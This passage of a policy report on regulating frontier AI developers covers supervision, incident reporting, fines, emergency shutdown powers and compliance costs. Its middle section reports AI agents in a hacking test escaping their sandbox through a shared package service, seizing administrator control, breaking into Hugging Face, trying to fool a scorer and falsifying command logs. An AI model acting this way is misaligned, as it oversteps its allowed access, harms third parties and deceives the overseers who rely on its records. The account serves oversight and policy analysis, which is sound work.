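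Random selection makes this good evidence that inspections can change how companies behave. However, the inspectors knew what an unguarded machine looked like, while AI examiners will often be unsure what a dangerous practice looks like. The researchers could also measure results by counting injuries, but AI catastrophes are too rare for that. Six developers are too few for a trial comparing inspected companies with uninspected ones, but a regulator could choose teams within each company at random and check whether the teams it visited went on to break fewer of the company's own safety rules than the others.

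*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), by Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser, studies a kind of supervision closer to what ARI proposes. The Federal Reserve divides the country into 12 districts, and its supervisors spend more time on the largest banks in each. A bank can therefore get extra attention because the other banks in its district are small. The researchers compared the largest banks in each district with similar banks that ranked lower in other districts. The banks that received more attention made safer loans, had steadier earnings and suffered less in downturns, but did not grow more slowly or make less profit.

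The study was not a randomized trial, so the biggest bank in a district may differ from its match in ways the data don't show. It also measured ordinary financial risk, which bankers have tracked for generations. It is decent evidence that extra supervision can make companies more careful without holding them back, but weak evidence that supervision can prevent a kind of accident that has never happened.

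Silicon Valley Bank is a counterexample. It roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, and failed in March 2023 after depositors withdrew more than $40 billion in a day. According to the Federal Reserve's own review, the bank had 31 open warnings from supervisors when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors had started drafting a formal agreement in August 2022 to make the bank fix its problems, but they hadn't finished it by the time the bank failed.

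The supervisors had underestimated some of the dangers, but they knew about many others and did too little about them. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* warns that supervisors without a credible threat of punishment can become "well-informed spectators to a catastrophic failure". These supervisors had enforcement powers but used them slowly. An AI regulator could set a deadline for every serious finding and, if the company missed it, send the finding to the head of the agency within a week. This would carry over well from banking because it doesn't depend on what the company makes.

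### Reporting incidents

A supervisor also depends on companies to report what goes wrong. The main texts differ on what counts and how soon a company has to report it:

| | California's SB 53 | FRONTIER Act (July) | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights | Only if it causes death or injury | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Only if it causes death or injury | Yes | If it leads to serious harm |
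| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours, to law enforcement | No separate deadline |
| Who gets the report | Office of Emergency Services | Under Secretary, and state attorneys general who opt in | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

California and the FRONTIER Act also count it as an incident when a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring, unless this happens in a test designed to elicit deception.

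None of these texts includes a general duty to report near misses, such as an agent that gets out of its test environment and does no damage. In aviation, NASA has run a confidential system for reporting near misses and other safety problems since 1976. It is open to pilots and other aviation workers, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reports it within ten days. The system removes names before sharing reports. Keeping reports anonymous would be much harder with six AI developers, since a few technical details could identify the company. An AI version would therefore have to rely mainly on the promise of no penalty, and that promise should not cover a company that knew about a danger and carried on.

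Reports also have to reach people who can act on them. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a government clearinghouse that would pass each report to a group of experts on hacking, biology, loss of control or model theft. Each group would have a response plan ready. If one company found a new way around its safeguards, for instance, other companies could check theirs before anyone exploited it.

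California's reporting system has produced little that the public can see. Its Cal OES portal accepts incident reports from developers and the public. It also accepts large developers' confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. The first annual report, with companies' names removed, is due in January 2027, according to the law firm O'Melveny. At a hearing on 10 August, a state official said the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

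KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons for the gap in the law: nobody was hurt, and the attack began in a safety test. OpenAI itself later asked the state to strengthen the law (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024 (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

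The EU has received at least one incident report. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to send each other messages. The European Commission has confirmed that OpenAI reported this but would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Without the date, outsiders cannot tell whether the company reported "without undue delay". A regulator could publish the dates of each incident and report without revealing anything sensitive.

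### The attack on Hugging Face

On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the attack. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis the same day. The two documents describe how a routine test became an attack on another company.

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well models can exploit known software flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access, and OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block hacking. But the agents shared an internal service that supplied them with software packages, and they found ways to leave messages on it and to reach the internet through it. OpenAI traces the problem back to the spring:

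| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Began leaving each other notes on the shared service during training | No response recorded |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the service | Around this time, an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator control of the service | An alert led staff to the message board, and on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
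| 4–6 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Discovered the takeover, shut the service down and rebuilt it |
| 7–8 July | Got back onto the internet and started a new message board | Restarted its hacking tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Didn't notice |
| 16–17 July | – | Read that Hugging Face had suffered a break-in, and asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe |
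| 19–20 July | Took over parts of OpenAI's research systems | Investigated a new alert, connected the two cases, stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

OpenAI told the public on 21 July, ten weeks after the first message. The agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of its software code. OpenAI says its own customers' data was not affected.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains why the agents did this. Many of their tasks were impossible because the flaw they had to use could not do what the task required. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents soon worked out how to generate the correct answers without solving the tasks. But they expected an automated scorer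 to check their methods, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it, although OpenAI had never set up such a check.

About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. They divided up the work, and some ran experiments to help the others even though doing so could ruin their own chances. They recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. METR examined roughly 1,300 transcripts, and in at least 96 of them an agent made the record show a different command from the one it ran. These cases were small trials, and the agents' stated aim was to deceive the scorer, not people.

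OpenAI's report describes the agents as looking for solutions to the test, while METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which was already on sale. OpenAI later reviewed one training run and found that serious unauthorised communication between agents had risen sharply during training, and that training had sometimes rewarded such behaviour.

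METR's investigation was unusually deep for a voluntary one. Two of its staff and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and questioned nine researchers. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, then most of the rest after they pointed out gaps. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of access to its models.

The company also set the limits of the investigation. It chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed to seven questions, which did not cover whether its safeguards had worked, how well it had responded or whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. It could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says this left out nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. The investigators couldn't run the research model. They had too much text to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two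 models involved, which sometimes described the agents' behaviour too charitably.

METR also admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected its judgement calls in drafting and editing. A public investigator with a legal right of entry would not have that worry. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, can demand evidence and publish its conclusions without the airline's permission. It cannot fine anyone, which makes it easier for people to talk to it.

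### What a supervisor could have known

A supervisor would have had some general warning. METR had already found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions, and that companies' monitoring varied in quality and could be fooled (*June 2026 progress report*, 2026). An examiner could reasonably have asked OpenAI how it monitored agents during tests and whether any of the tests were impossible to pass.

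An examiner's best specific opportunity was the alert of Saturday 27 June, which OpenAI's staff had connected to the message board and to agents using the service to reach other parts of the network. An examiner who read the security log on Monday would have had eight days before the tests restarted after the shutdown and 12 days before the break-in at Hugging Face. The discovery on 5 July that agents had taken over the service was an even clearer sign, but it left only two days before the restart.

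To use these opportunities, the supervisor would have needed to see internal alerts as they came in, including those that staff had judged harmless. It would also have needed the right to question the people on call, to demand a written explanation of why it was safe to resume, and to order a short pause in one kind of test. ARI's quarterly filings might not have arrived until August, too late to help.

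A duty to report incidents might not have helped either. The FRONTIER Act's 72 hours start when the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred. The bill doesn't define "loss of control", so the deadline depends on when OpenAI should have recognised it:

| When the 72 hours start | Report due | Before the break-in on 11 July? |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June, the first alert | 30 June | Yes |
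| 5 July, discovery of the takeover | 8 July | Yes |
| 20 July, link to Hugging Face | 23 July | No |

OpenAI's on-call staff didn't think the June test had to stop, so they probably wouldn't have reported it as a loss of control. Congress could make the duty to report clear by requiring a report whenever an agent gets unauthorised internet access or administrator control, even if nobody is harmed. In August, Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containment to the bill.

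It is speculation that a supervisor would have prevented the attack. Neither report gives the number of other alerts OpenAI's staff received that week, and this one may have looked unremarkable among hundreds. Suppose an examiner had a 70% chance of reading it in time, a 50% chance of recognising the danger after reading it, and then a 60% chance of getting the tests paused. The chance of preventing the attack would be

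0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 21%

If each step had a 90% chance of success, the combined chance would be 73%. These numbers are invented to illustrate why supervisors need skill and authority as well as access. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. It also says that its new system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but it makes that claim already knowing what to look for.

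OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and expects them to pause the work if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. A supervisor's examiners could test this new system by planting a harmless imitation of the June activity at a weekend, without warning, and timing the response.

They would also have to choose which models to watch most closely, and the obvious method could have misled them in this case. Mehta proposes a score for how much damage a model could do:

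score = training computation × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach each run from 0 to 1. A public chatbot that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, with an autonomy of 0.3 and a reach of 1, scores 3 × 10²⁵. A research model trained with the same compute that has full autonomy but runs only in an isolated test might have a reach of 0.01 and score 10²⁴, one-thirtieth as much. Yet an isolated research model led the attack on Hugging Face. Mehta anticipates part of this problem by setting a minimum reach for very capable models and recalculating the score when a model's reach changes. But in July the agents extended their own reach, and OpenAI took 11 days to find out.

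## Ordering corrections, fining and stopping a developer

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argue that regulators should begin with persuasion and turn to harsher sanctions only when it fails. Companies then have a reason to cooperate early, provided they believe the harsher sanctions will follow. The table sets out the sanctions in three texts, from mildest to harshest:

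| Sanction | FRONTIER Act (July text) | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private request | A verifier recommends fixes, and the developer must reply within 14 days | Officials can ask, and the developer can decline | The AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" |
| Public finding | The developer publishes redacted audit and verifier reports | A yearly state report without companies' names | At the Commission's discretion |
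| Corrective order | From a federal court, if an attorney general sues | None | The Commission can require a provider to comply or reduce a risk |
| Fine | Up to $1 million per violation per day, from a court | Up to $1 million per violation, from a court | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, from the Commission |
| Restriction of a model | Emergency order from the Commerce Secretary | None | The Commission |
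| Recall | The same order can suspend a model already in use | None | The Commission |
| Halt to training or internal use | The same order | None | No clear power before a model reaches the market |

An attorney general seeking a fine under either American text has to prove in court that the developer broke a specific duty, and the developer can appeal in the usual way. New York's law works similarly, with a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The European Commission decides on fines itself, after sending the provider its preliminary findings and hearing the provider's reply. The Commission can require a provider to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The provider can challenge the Commission in the EU's courts, which can cancel, lower or raise a fine.

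An American agency would find it harder to impose fines itself. In 2024, the Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Jarkesy* that anyone the SEC accuses of fraud has a right to a jury trial before paying a civil penalty. Leaving fines to the courts avoids this problem, but the Justice Department could then decide not to sue over a violation the Under Secretary's experts had found.

The MONITOR Act's main sanction is refusing approval. The SAFE AI Act would add civil penalties and a power to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs. Hashim and colleagues report that both bills and the revised FRONTIER Act would let the government block dangerous models.

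### A missing duty to fix problems

The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives has a gap between fines and emergency orders. If a verifier finds a developer's precautions inadequate, the developer must describe what it has done or intends to do about the recommendations, but the sections on verification don't expressly require it to carry them out. The Under Secretary would have to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, yet the bill's list of violations that can lead to a fine does not clearly include breaking those rules. A developer could probably avoid a fine by replying on time and truthfully saying that it will do very little.

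The next step would be an emergency order, which requires a present or impending catastrophic risk. *Congress moves at tech pace* similarly objects that officials could see a lot but act only on large events. Congress could fill this gap by letting the Under Secretary order a specific fix by a set date, with a fine for missing the deadline.

A broader duty to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks would also help, because a court could then penalise a careless design even if the developer had filed all its reports. In September, Stan reported that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would impose this duty.

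### How large a fine has to be

A fine deters a company that cares only about money if

size of the fine × chance of being caught > gain from the violation

California's maximum is tiny by this measure. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The quarter had 132,480 minutes, so the company took in $1 million about every

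$1,000,000 ÷ ($17,000,000,000 ÷ 132,480) ≈ 7.8 minutes

Imagine that a developer gains $200 million by releasing a model a month before it finishes the tests that its safety framework requires. The chance of being caught would have to exceed the figure in the last column for the largest possible fine to deter it:

| Rule | Largest fine | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | No chance is high enough |
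| FRONTIER Act, 30 days | $30 million | No chance is high enough |
| FRONTIER Act, violation continues for a year | $365 million | 55% |
| EU AI Act, turnover of $5.6 billion | $168 million | No chance is high enough |
| EU AI Act, turnover of $50 billion | $1.5 billion | 13% |

The two EU rows could describe the same company a year apart. The Act bases the maximum fine on turnover in the previous financial year, which makes the maximum far too low for a company growing this fast. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion, or $5.6 billion annualized. A maximum based on the most recent four quarters would keep up better with the company's growth.

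An attorney general could claim several violations at once, and companies also worry about their reputations and government contracts. So even small fines have some effect, mainly by making a violation official and public.

Evidence from another industry suggests that fines deter violations better than warnings do. In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005), Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward studied water pollution from American pulp and paper mills. In the year after an additional fine, the statewide violation rate fell by about two-thirds, largely because other mills took the regulator more seriously. Sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect. But the mills had to report their pollution regularly, which made violations much easier to find than a skipped AI test would be.

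Very large fines can also discourage honesty. If a violation carries a $100 million fine and has a 20% chance of being discovered, staying silent costs $20 million on average. A company that cares only about money will report itself only if the regulator cuts the fine below $20 million or adds a penalty of more than $400 million for concealment. At the FRONTIER Act's $1 million a day, a penalty that large would require more than 400 days of concealment. The revised Act would add civil penalties for near misses, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. These should apply to companies that hide near misses, because penalizing the near misses themselves would give companies less reason to report them.

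### EU enforcement since August

The Commission gained powers over general-purpose models in August. By early December, it does not appear to have announced a fine, restriction or recall under them, though it may have made confidential requests for information. Providers still have until August 2027 to bring models they released before August 2025 into line with the Act.

Four months is a short time by the Commission's standards. The strictest duties in the EU's Digital Services Act began to apply to the social network X in August 2023. The Commission opened formal proceedings that December and imposed its first fine, of €120 million, two years later. If its first AI case took as long, the developer could release several generations of models before the decision.

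### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). The case is a good test of what a state can do with lawyers and courts but no specialised regulator.

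A lawsuit has some advantages over METR's voluntary investigation. The state can demand documents and question people under oath, and OpenAI cannot limit the inquiry to seven agreed questions. If the state wins, a judge may be able to order changes to OpenAI's safeguards, and other developers would learn that they can be liable for what their agents do during a test.

But the state filed its case 18 weeks after the break-in, and a final decision could take years. The judge will also have to decide which safeguards were adequate in July 2026, probably by choosing between experts hired by each side. A regulator with published standards could have settled much of that question before the attack.

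Penalties under general laws can also have little to do with the danger. California's Unfair Competition Law, which the state often uses against businesses, allows up to $2,500 per violation. If a court applied it and counted each of the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack as one violation, the maximum would be $1.75 million. If the court instead counted each of OpenAI's California customers, the maximum would be enormous.

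The case also depends on unusually good public evidence, which exists because OpenAI published a long technical report and gave METR access. A developer that expects a lawsuit may publish less.

### Emergency orders

Lawsuits are too slow for a model that may cause a disaster this week. ARI and the FRONTIER Act would both let officials stop one immediately, but they differ on how soon a judge gets involved:

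| | ARI's blueprint | FRONTIER Act (July text) |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Senior officials in offices named by the law | The Commerce Secretary |
| Trigger | Present or imminent severe harm | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| First order | Lapses after 72 hours unless officials go to court | Lapses after 45 days at most |
| Longer order | Stays in force while a court considers it, up to a fixed limit | 90 days at a time, after a written finding |
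| Proof | Substantial evidence | "Adequate evidence" at a hearing held by the department |
| Court's role | Has to uphold the order | Can overturn a longer order if it is arbitrary or unlawful |

Under ARI's plan, an order issued at 6 p.m. on a Friday would lapse at 6 p.m. on Monday unless officials had asked a court to extend it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the same order could last more than six weeks before the developer could bring an ordinary court challenge, though the developer could raise constitutional claims at any time. The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. But the Secretary could choose the hearing officer.

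In American law, "substantial evidence" means enough relevant evidence for a reasonable person to accept a conclusion. This is less strict than it sounds, since it requires less than proof that the conclusion is probably true. Officials could gather such evidence on hacking over a weekend, because a run on a test like Zero Energy takes hours. A laboratory trial in biology takes months, so a court would have to accept weaker evidence there, such as written tests and expert opinion.

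Deciding what counts as imminent is harder. If a model could help someone make a virus, but officials don't know of anyone trying, a judge might reasonably say that no harm is imminent. By the time officials found someone trying, it could be too late. Congress could solve this by covering cases in which the chance to prevent severe harm is about to disappear, such as when a developer plans to publish a dangerous model's weights the next morning.

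Congress could instead require officials to go to a judge first. Federal judges can grant temporary restraining orders within hours, so letting officials issue an emergency order themselves may save only a day or so. That day would matter if a model were already attacking computers, but officials would have little excuse for bypassing the court over a planned release that is still two weeks away.

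ARI would also make developers write conditions for stopping into their safety frameworks, so an emergency order should rarely be necessary. If a developer and the regulator disagreed about whether a precaution was adequate, development or deployment would stop until they resolved the dispute. That would give developers a strong reason to settle quickly, but it could also let an official stop a company's work by refusing to accept its precautions. The regulator would need a deadline for these disputes too.

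It is hard to choose a start date for the SAFE AI Act's emergency power, because most of the draft's other duties would begin only 18 months after it became law. If the power started at once, officials could stop a model long before they had evaluators inside the companies to tell them which one to stop. If it started with the other duties, they couldn't use it for those 18 months. It would be better to start the emergency power and incident reporting together, as early as possible, and give companies longer to prepare for the rest.

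The AI Kill Switch Act would let Homeland Security order a company to shut off a model, but the department would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Officials could also order a company to slow a model down. A company that defied a shutdown order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*. The FRONTIER Act's maximum penalty is $10 million.

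Neither amount would be enough on its own. Anthropic earned about $185 million a day in the third quarter, so a model that brought in a tenth of that would earn more each day than the FRONTIER Act's fine. The threat of prison is probably more persuasive. Under that Act, anyone who wilfully violates an emergency order could be imprisoned for up to ten years, and a court would have to order the company to comply.

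California may create its own version. On 18 November, the state published recommendations that include the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap how far AI can improve itself. The governor-elect has promised to work on them with the legislature from January. Bureau of AI objects that neither these recommendations nor SAFE's outline defines what evidence would justify a shutdown. It also recommends rehearsing shutdowns, since an order is of little use if nobody knows how to carry it out or what else would stop working.

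### Political misuse

An official who can stop a model can also threaten to stop it. In September 1972, while the Washington Post was investigating Watergate, President Nixon predicted on a White House tape that the paper would have trouble renewing its television licences. A few months later, groups that included his supporters challenged the licences of the company's Florida stations. The company kept the licences, but the fight was expensive.

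A President could put similar pressure on a developer that criticised the administration or refused a military contract, or could spare a favoured rival. But a formal power with limits could be less open to abuse than the government's informal vetting of models, which has no published criteria.

The FRONTIER Act puts useful limits on the government's power to restrict models. The Secretary must send Congress a copy of each order within three days and show the developer the information behind it, and can't issue a second provisional order on the same facts. The Act also bars officials from using other means to restrict models over imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could sue any official who did. Anthropic has proposed a bill that would effectively make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill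 only kicks in if 50 deaths*.

These limits have two gaps. The Act requires the Secretary to publish 90-day orders but not provisional ones, so voters might not hear about a six-week halt unless the developer told them. The ban on other methods applies only when imminent catastrophic risk is a substantial part of the reason for acting, so an administration that cited espionage or trade instead could argue that it could still use export controls.

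ARI's early court review is a better protection, because officials would have to defend their evidence to a judge within days. Congress could also require officials to publish every order promptly, with secret details removed, and to explain how competing models performed on the same tests. An order against one company would look suspicious if a rival's model had scored just as badly and stayed on sale. These requirements would not delay an emergency order, since officials could meet them afterwards.

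### Once the weights are public

All of these powers work best on a model that runs on its developer's own servers. Someone with a one-gigabit connection can download a one-terabyte model in

8 trillion bits ÷ 1 billion bits per second = 8,000 seconds ≈ 2.2 hours

If a developer published a model's weights, people around the world could have copies within hours. An emergency order later that day could make the developer remove its download page and stop issuing updates. Under the FRONTIER Act, the order would also bind the developer's affiliates and anyone who knowingly worked with them to defy it, and would cover altered versions of the model. It would not bind people unconnected to the developer who already had copies and were acting on their own, many of them in other countries.

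A regulator could still ask hosting sites to take down copies. That might slow down careless users, but a determined user needs to find only one that remains.

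## Weighing the cost and delay to developers

Opponents of a frontier regulator make four main objections: compliance costs money, reviews delay useful products, rules protect large firms from small ones, and a regulated country falls behind its rivals. These objections can conflict, though people often treat them as one. A month-long review, for instance, costs the leading company money but gives its smaller competitors a month to catch up.

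### The price of compliance

Few people have published cost estimates for frontier rules, and none of the main ones comes from a developer's accounts. *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), from the non-profit The Future Society, gives the most detailed estimate, for a strict draft of the AI Act from the European Parliament. It assumed that each model would need five extra staff for three to five months, at San Francisco salaries, plus an outside evaluation, technical documents and a quality management system. The total was about €820,000 for a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP (1.34% of the investment in the model) and €1.4 million for one trained with 10²⁶ (0.07%).

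The Future Society, which wanted stricter rules, left out the cost of tests that companies already ran. Its figure for an outside evaluation of the largest models, €410,000, also looks low today. A biology trial might need 920 people to rule out that a model doubles novices' success, and €410,000 would pay each of them about €450 for eight weeks' work.

The final Act has different duties. According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, the Act's code of practice remarks that dealing with systemic risks "merits significant investment of time and resources" but gives no cost figure. The same article cites a German government cost estimate of roughly $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year afterwards, but for "high-risk" systems, a separate category that includes hiring software.

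In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, asked leading chatbots to read the RAISE Act and estimate how many hours of work it would create. They estimated 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours a year after that. These are educated guesses, because chatbots have no records of actual compliance costs. CSIS notes that legislators later removed the law's requirement for outside evaluations.

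Rinehart's earlier *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?* looks at a reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden. The department expected quarterly reports to take 5,000 hours a year across up to 15 companies, or 333 hours each if there were 15. The US Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups replied that this estimate was much too low. Official paperwork estimates can be far off in either direction. The Government Accountability Office found one that was as much as $270 million too low and another that was more than 12 million hours too high.

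None of the three bills in Congress seems to have an official estimate of developers' costs. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53 discusses costs to the state, such as running a public computing cluster.

The table compares these figures with the spending of a company at the bottom of the FRONTIER Act's top tier, which spends about $3.3 billion a year. The assumptions are that the company releases four models a year, spends 60% of its money on computing and pays $300 for an hour of staff time, and that a euro costs $1.15. The verifier's staffing level is invented, and each person is costed at $540,000.

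| Cost | Amount per year | Share of AI spending |
|---|---|---|
| Federal reporting rule, 333 hours | $100,000 | 0.003% |
| RAISE Act, top of Rinehart's first-year range | $840,000 | 0.03% |
| The Future Society's estimate for four of the largest models | $6.5 million | 0.2% |
| A verifier with 20 staff, plus 40 employees to answer its questions | $32 million | 1% |
| Monitoring that takes up 20% of computing power | $400 million | 12% |

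Paperwork would be a small expense for this company even if the estimates were ten times too low, but precautions might not be. The last row applies the reported overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring to all of the company's computing, which probably overstates the expense. OpenAI also adopted the monitoring without a law requiring it. A fair estimate would count only the precautions that a developer wouldn't otherwise take, and outsiders don't know which those are.

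The main objection to audits is that nobody knows how to do them. NetChoice (2026), a trade group for internet companies, told Illinois legislators that their audit requirement was an "impossible compliance burden". It argued that frontier safety has no recognised auditing standards or certified auditors, yet companies would face penalties of up to $3 million from January 2028. This is a fair complaint about the state of the field. But the companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to hire outside auditors. They presumably think somebody can do the audits, though checking a company against its own standards is easier.

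Some compliance costs may also fall as models improve. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) argues that future AI systems will do many compliance tasks cheaply and without supervision. It suggests that a law could delay a duty until automation brings the cost of compliance below a set level. Relying on automation would suit record-keeping and drafting reports, but it would be riskier for safety tests, because a developer's model could end up writing the evidence for its own release.

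### What drug approval shows about delay

Drug regulation offers the best evidence on the harm that waiting for approval can do. In the early 1960s, an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children, most of them outside the United States. But people can also die because a drug is approved late. In a 1985 article in the *Cato Journal*, Dale Gieringer estimated that each decade the FDA's extra caution, compared with regulators abroad, prevented 5,000 to 10,000 casualties, while its delays led to 21,000 to 120,000 deaths. The width of the second range suggests how rough the estimate is.

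In 1992, Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted deadlines. *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts* (Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues) reports that approval times fell from 24.2 to 14.2 months, and attributes about two-thirds of the fall between 1991 and 2002 to the new system. Most of the effect came in the first five years.

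Patients seem to have gained overall. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that faster access to drugs saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that unsafe drugs took no more than about 56,000 years of life, even if the new system was to blame for every withdrawal and the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody. However, they calculated the years saved by converting economic gains into health, not by counting patients. Another paper by Philipson gives a closer comparison in dollars, with a gain of $18 billion to $31 billion against a safety cost of at most $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion.

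The deadlines may have made drug approvals less safe. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) describes a study by Daniel Carpenter and colleagues, who found that FDA approvals bunched in the two months before a deadline. Drugs approved in those two months were three times as likely to come off the market later. The FDA replied that its own figures showed somewhat more withdrawals, but that the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers rechecked their work and stood by it, according to CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*.

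In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) used a longer run of data and again linked approvals just before deadlines to more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. They suspect that reviewers cut short the final discussions, where they normally settle warning labels and risk management plans. They accept that deadlines could still be worthwhile if faster decisions help enough patients.

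The fees may well have helped while the deadlines did some harm. Extra reviewers can shorten a review without making it less careful, but a deadline can force a decision before reviewers are ready. An AI regulator with a 30-day limit and too few testers would probably repeat the FDA's problem, so Congress should fund the testers before the limit takes effect.

A delayed drug may be a patient's only treatment, while people waiting for a new AI model can still use the old one. An unsafe drug mostly harms the people who take it, so researchers can put an upper limit on the damage, but they could not do that for a model that might help someone start an epidemic.

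Take the imaginary model from the discussion of the FRONTIER Act's benefit test, which adds $2 billion a year to what an older model already provides. A 30-day hold would cost

$2 billion × 30 ÷ 365 ≈ $164 million

The hold would be worth its cost if it lowered the chance of a $1.3 trillion epidemic by more than about one in 7,900. If a regulator held all 40 of a year's models for 30 days, including the safe ones, the cost would be about $6.6 billion. To justify that cost, its reviews would have to cut the yearly chance of such an epidemic by half a percentage point. That is much harder to achieve, which is a reason to release most models quickly and hold only the few that raise a specific concern.

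A hold can also leave people less safe, because a model that is good at finding software flaws helps defenders as well as attackers. Giving selected organisations early access would avoid most of this harm.

### Why reactors became expensive

Critics of regulation often point to nuclear power, where the effects of safety rules built up over decades. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution by replacing coal and gas. If safety rules stopped utilities from building more reactors, the rules may have caused more deaths than they prevented.

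American reactors became far more expensive in the 1970s and 1980s, but researchers disagree about how much of the increase regulation caused. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020), by Philip Eash-Gates, Jessika Trancik and colleagues, traces more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors such as supervising labour. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. In recent projects, workers were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected.

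Regulators may still be partly responsible, because safety rules can themselves create a need for supervision and rework. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered changes to plants already under construction. In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus found that costs fell in South Korea, which also regulates its reactors but built the same few designs repeatedly. Critics replied that the comparison left out interest, which makes up most of the cost of delay.

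Delay is very expensive for a utility with a half-built reactor because it pays interest while the plant produces nothing. If it has borrowed $5 billion at 8%, each year of delay costs it $400 million. But an AI developer whose model is under review can still use its chips to train other models or serve customers. Its situation is closer to the utility's when a rule changes partway through a training run and forces it to start again. Washington's secret review criteria and sudden restrictions in 2026 made such restarts a greater risk than a strict published rule would.

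### Whether rules protect large firms

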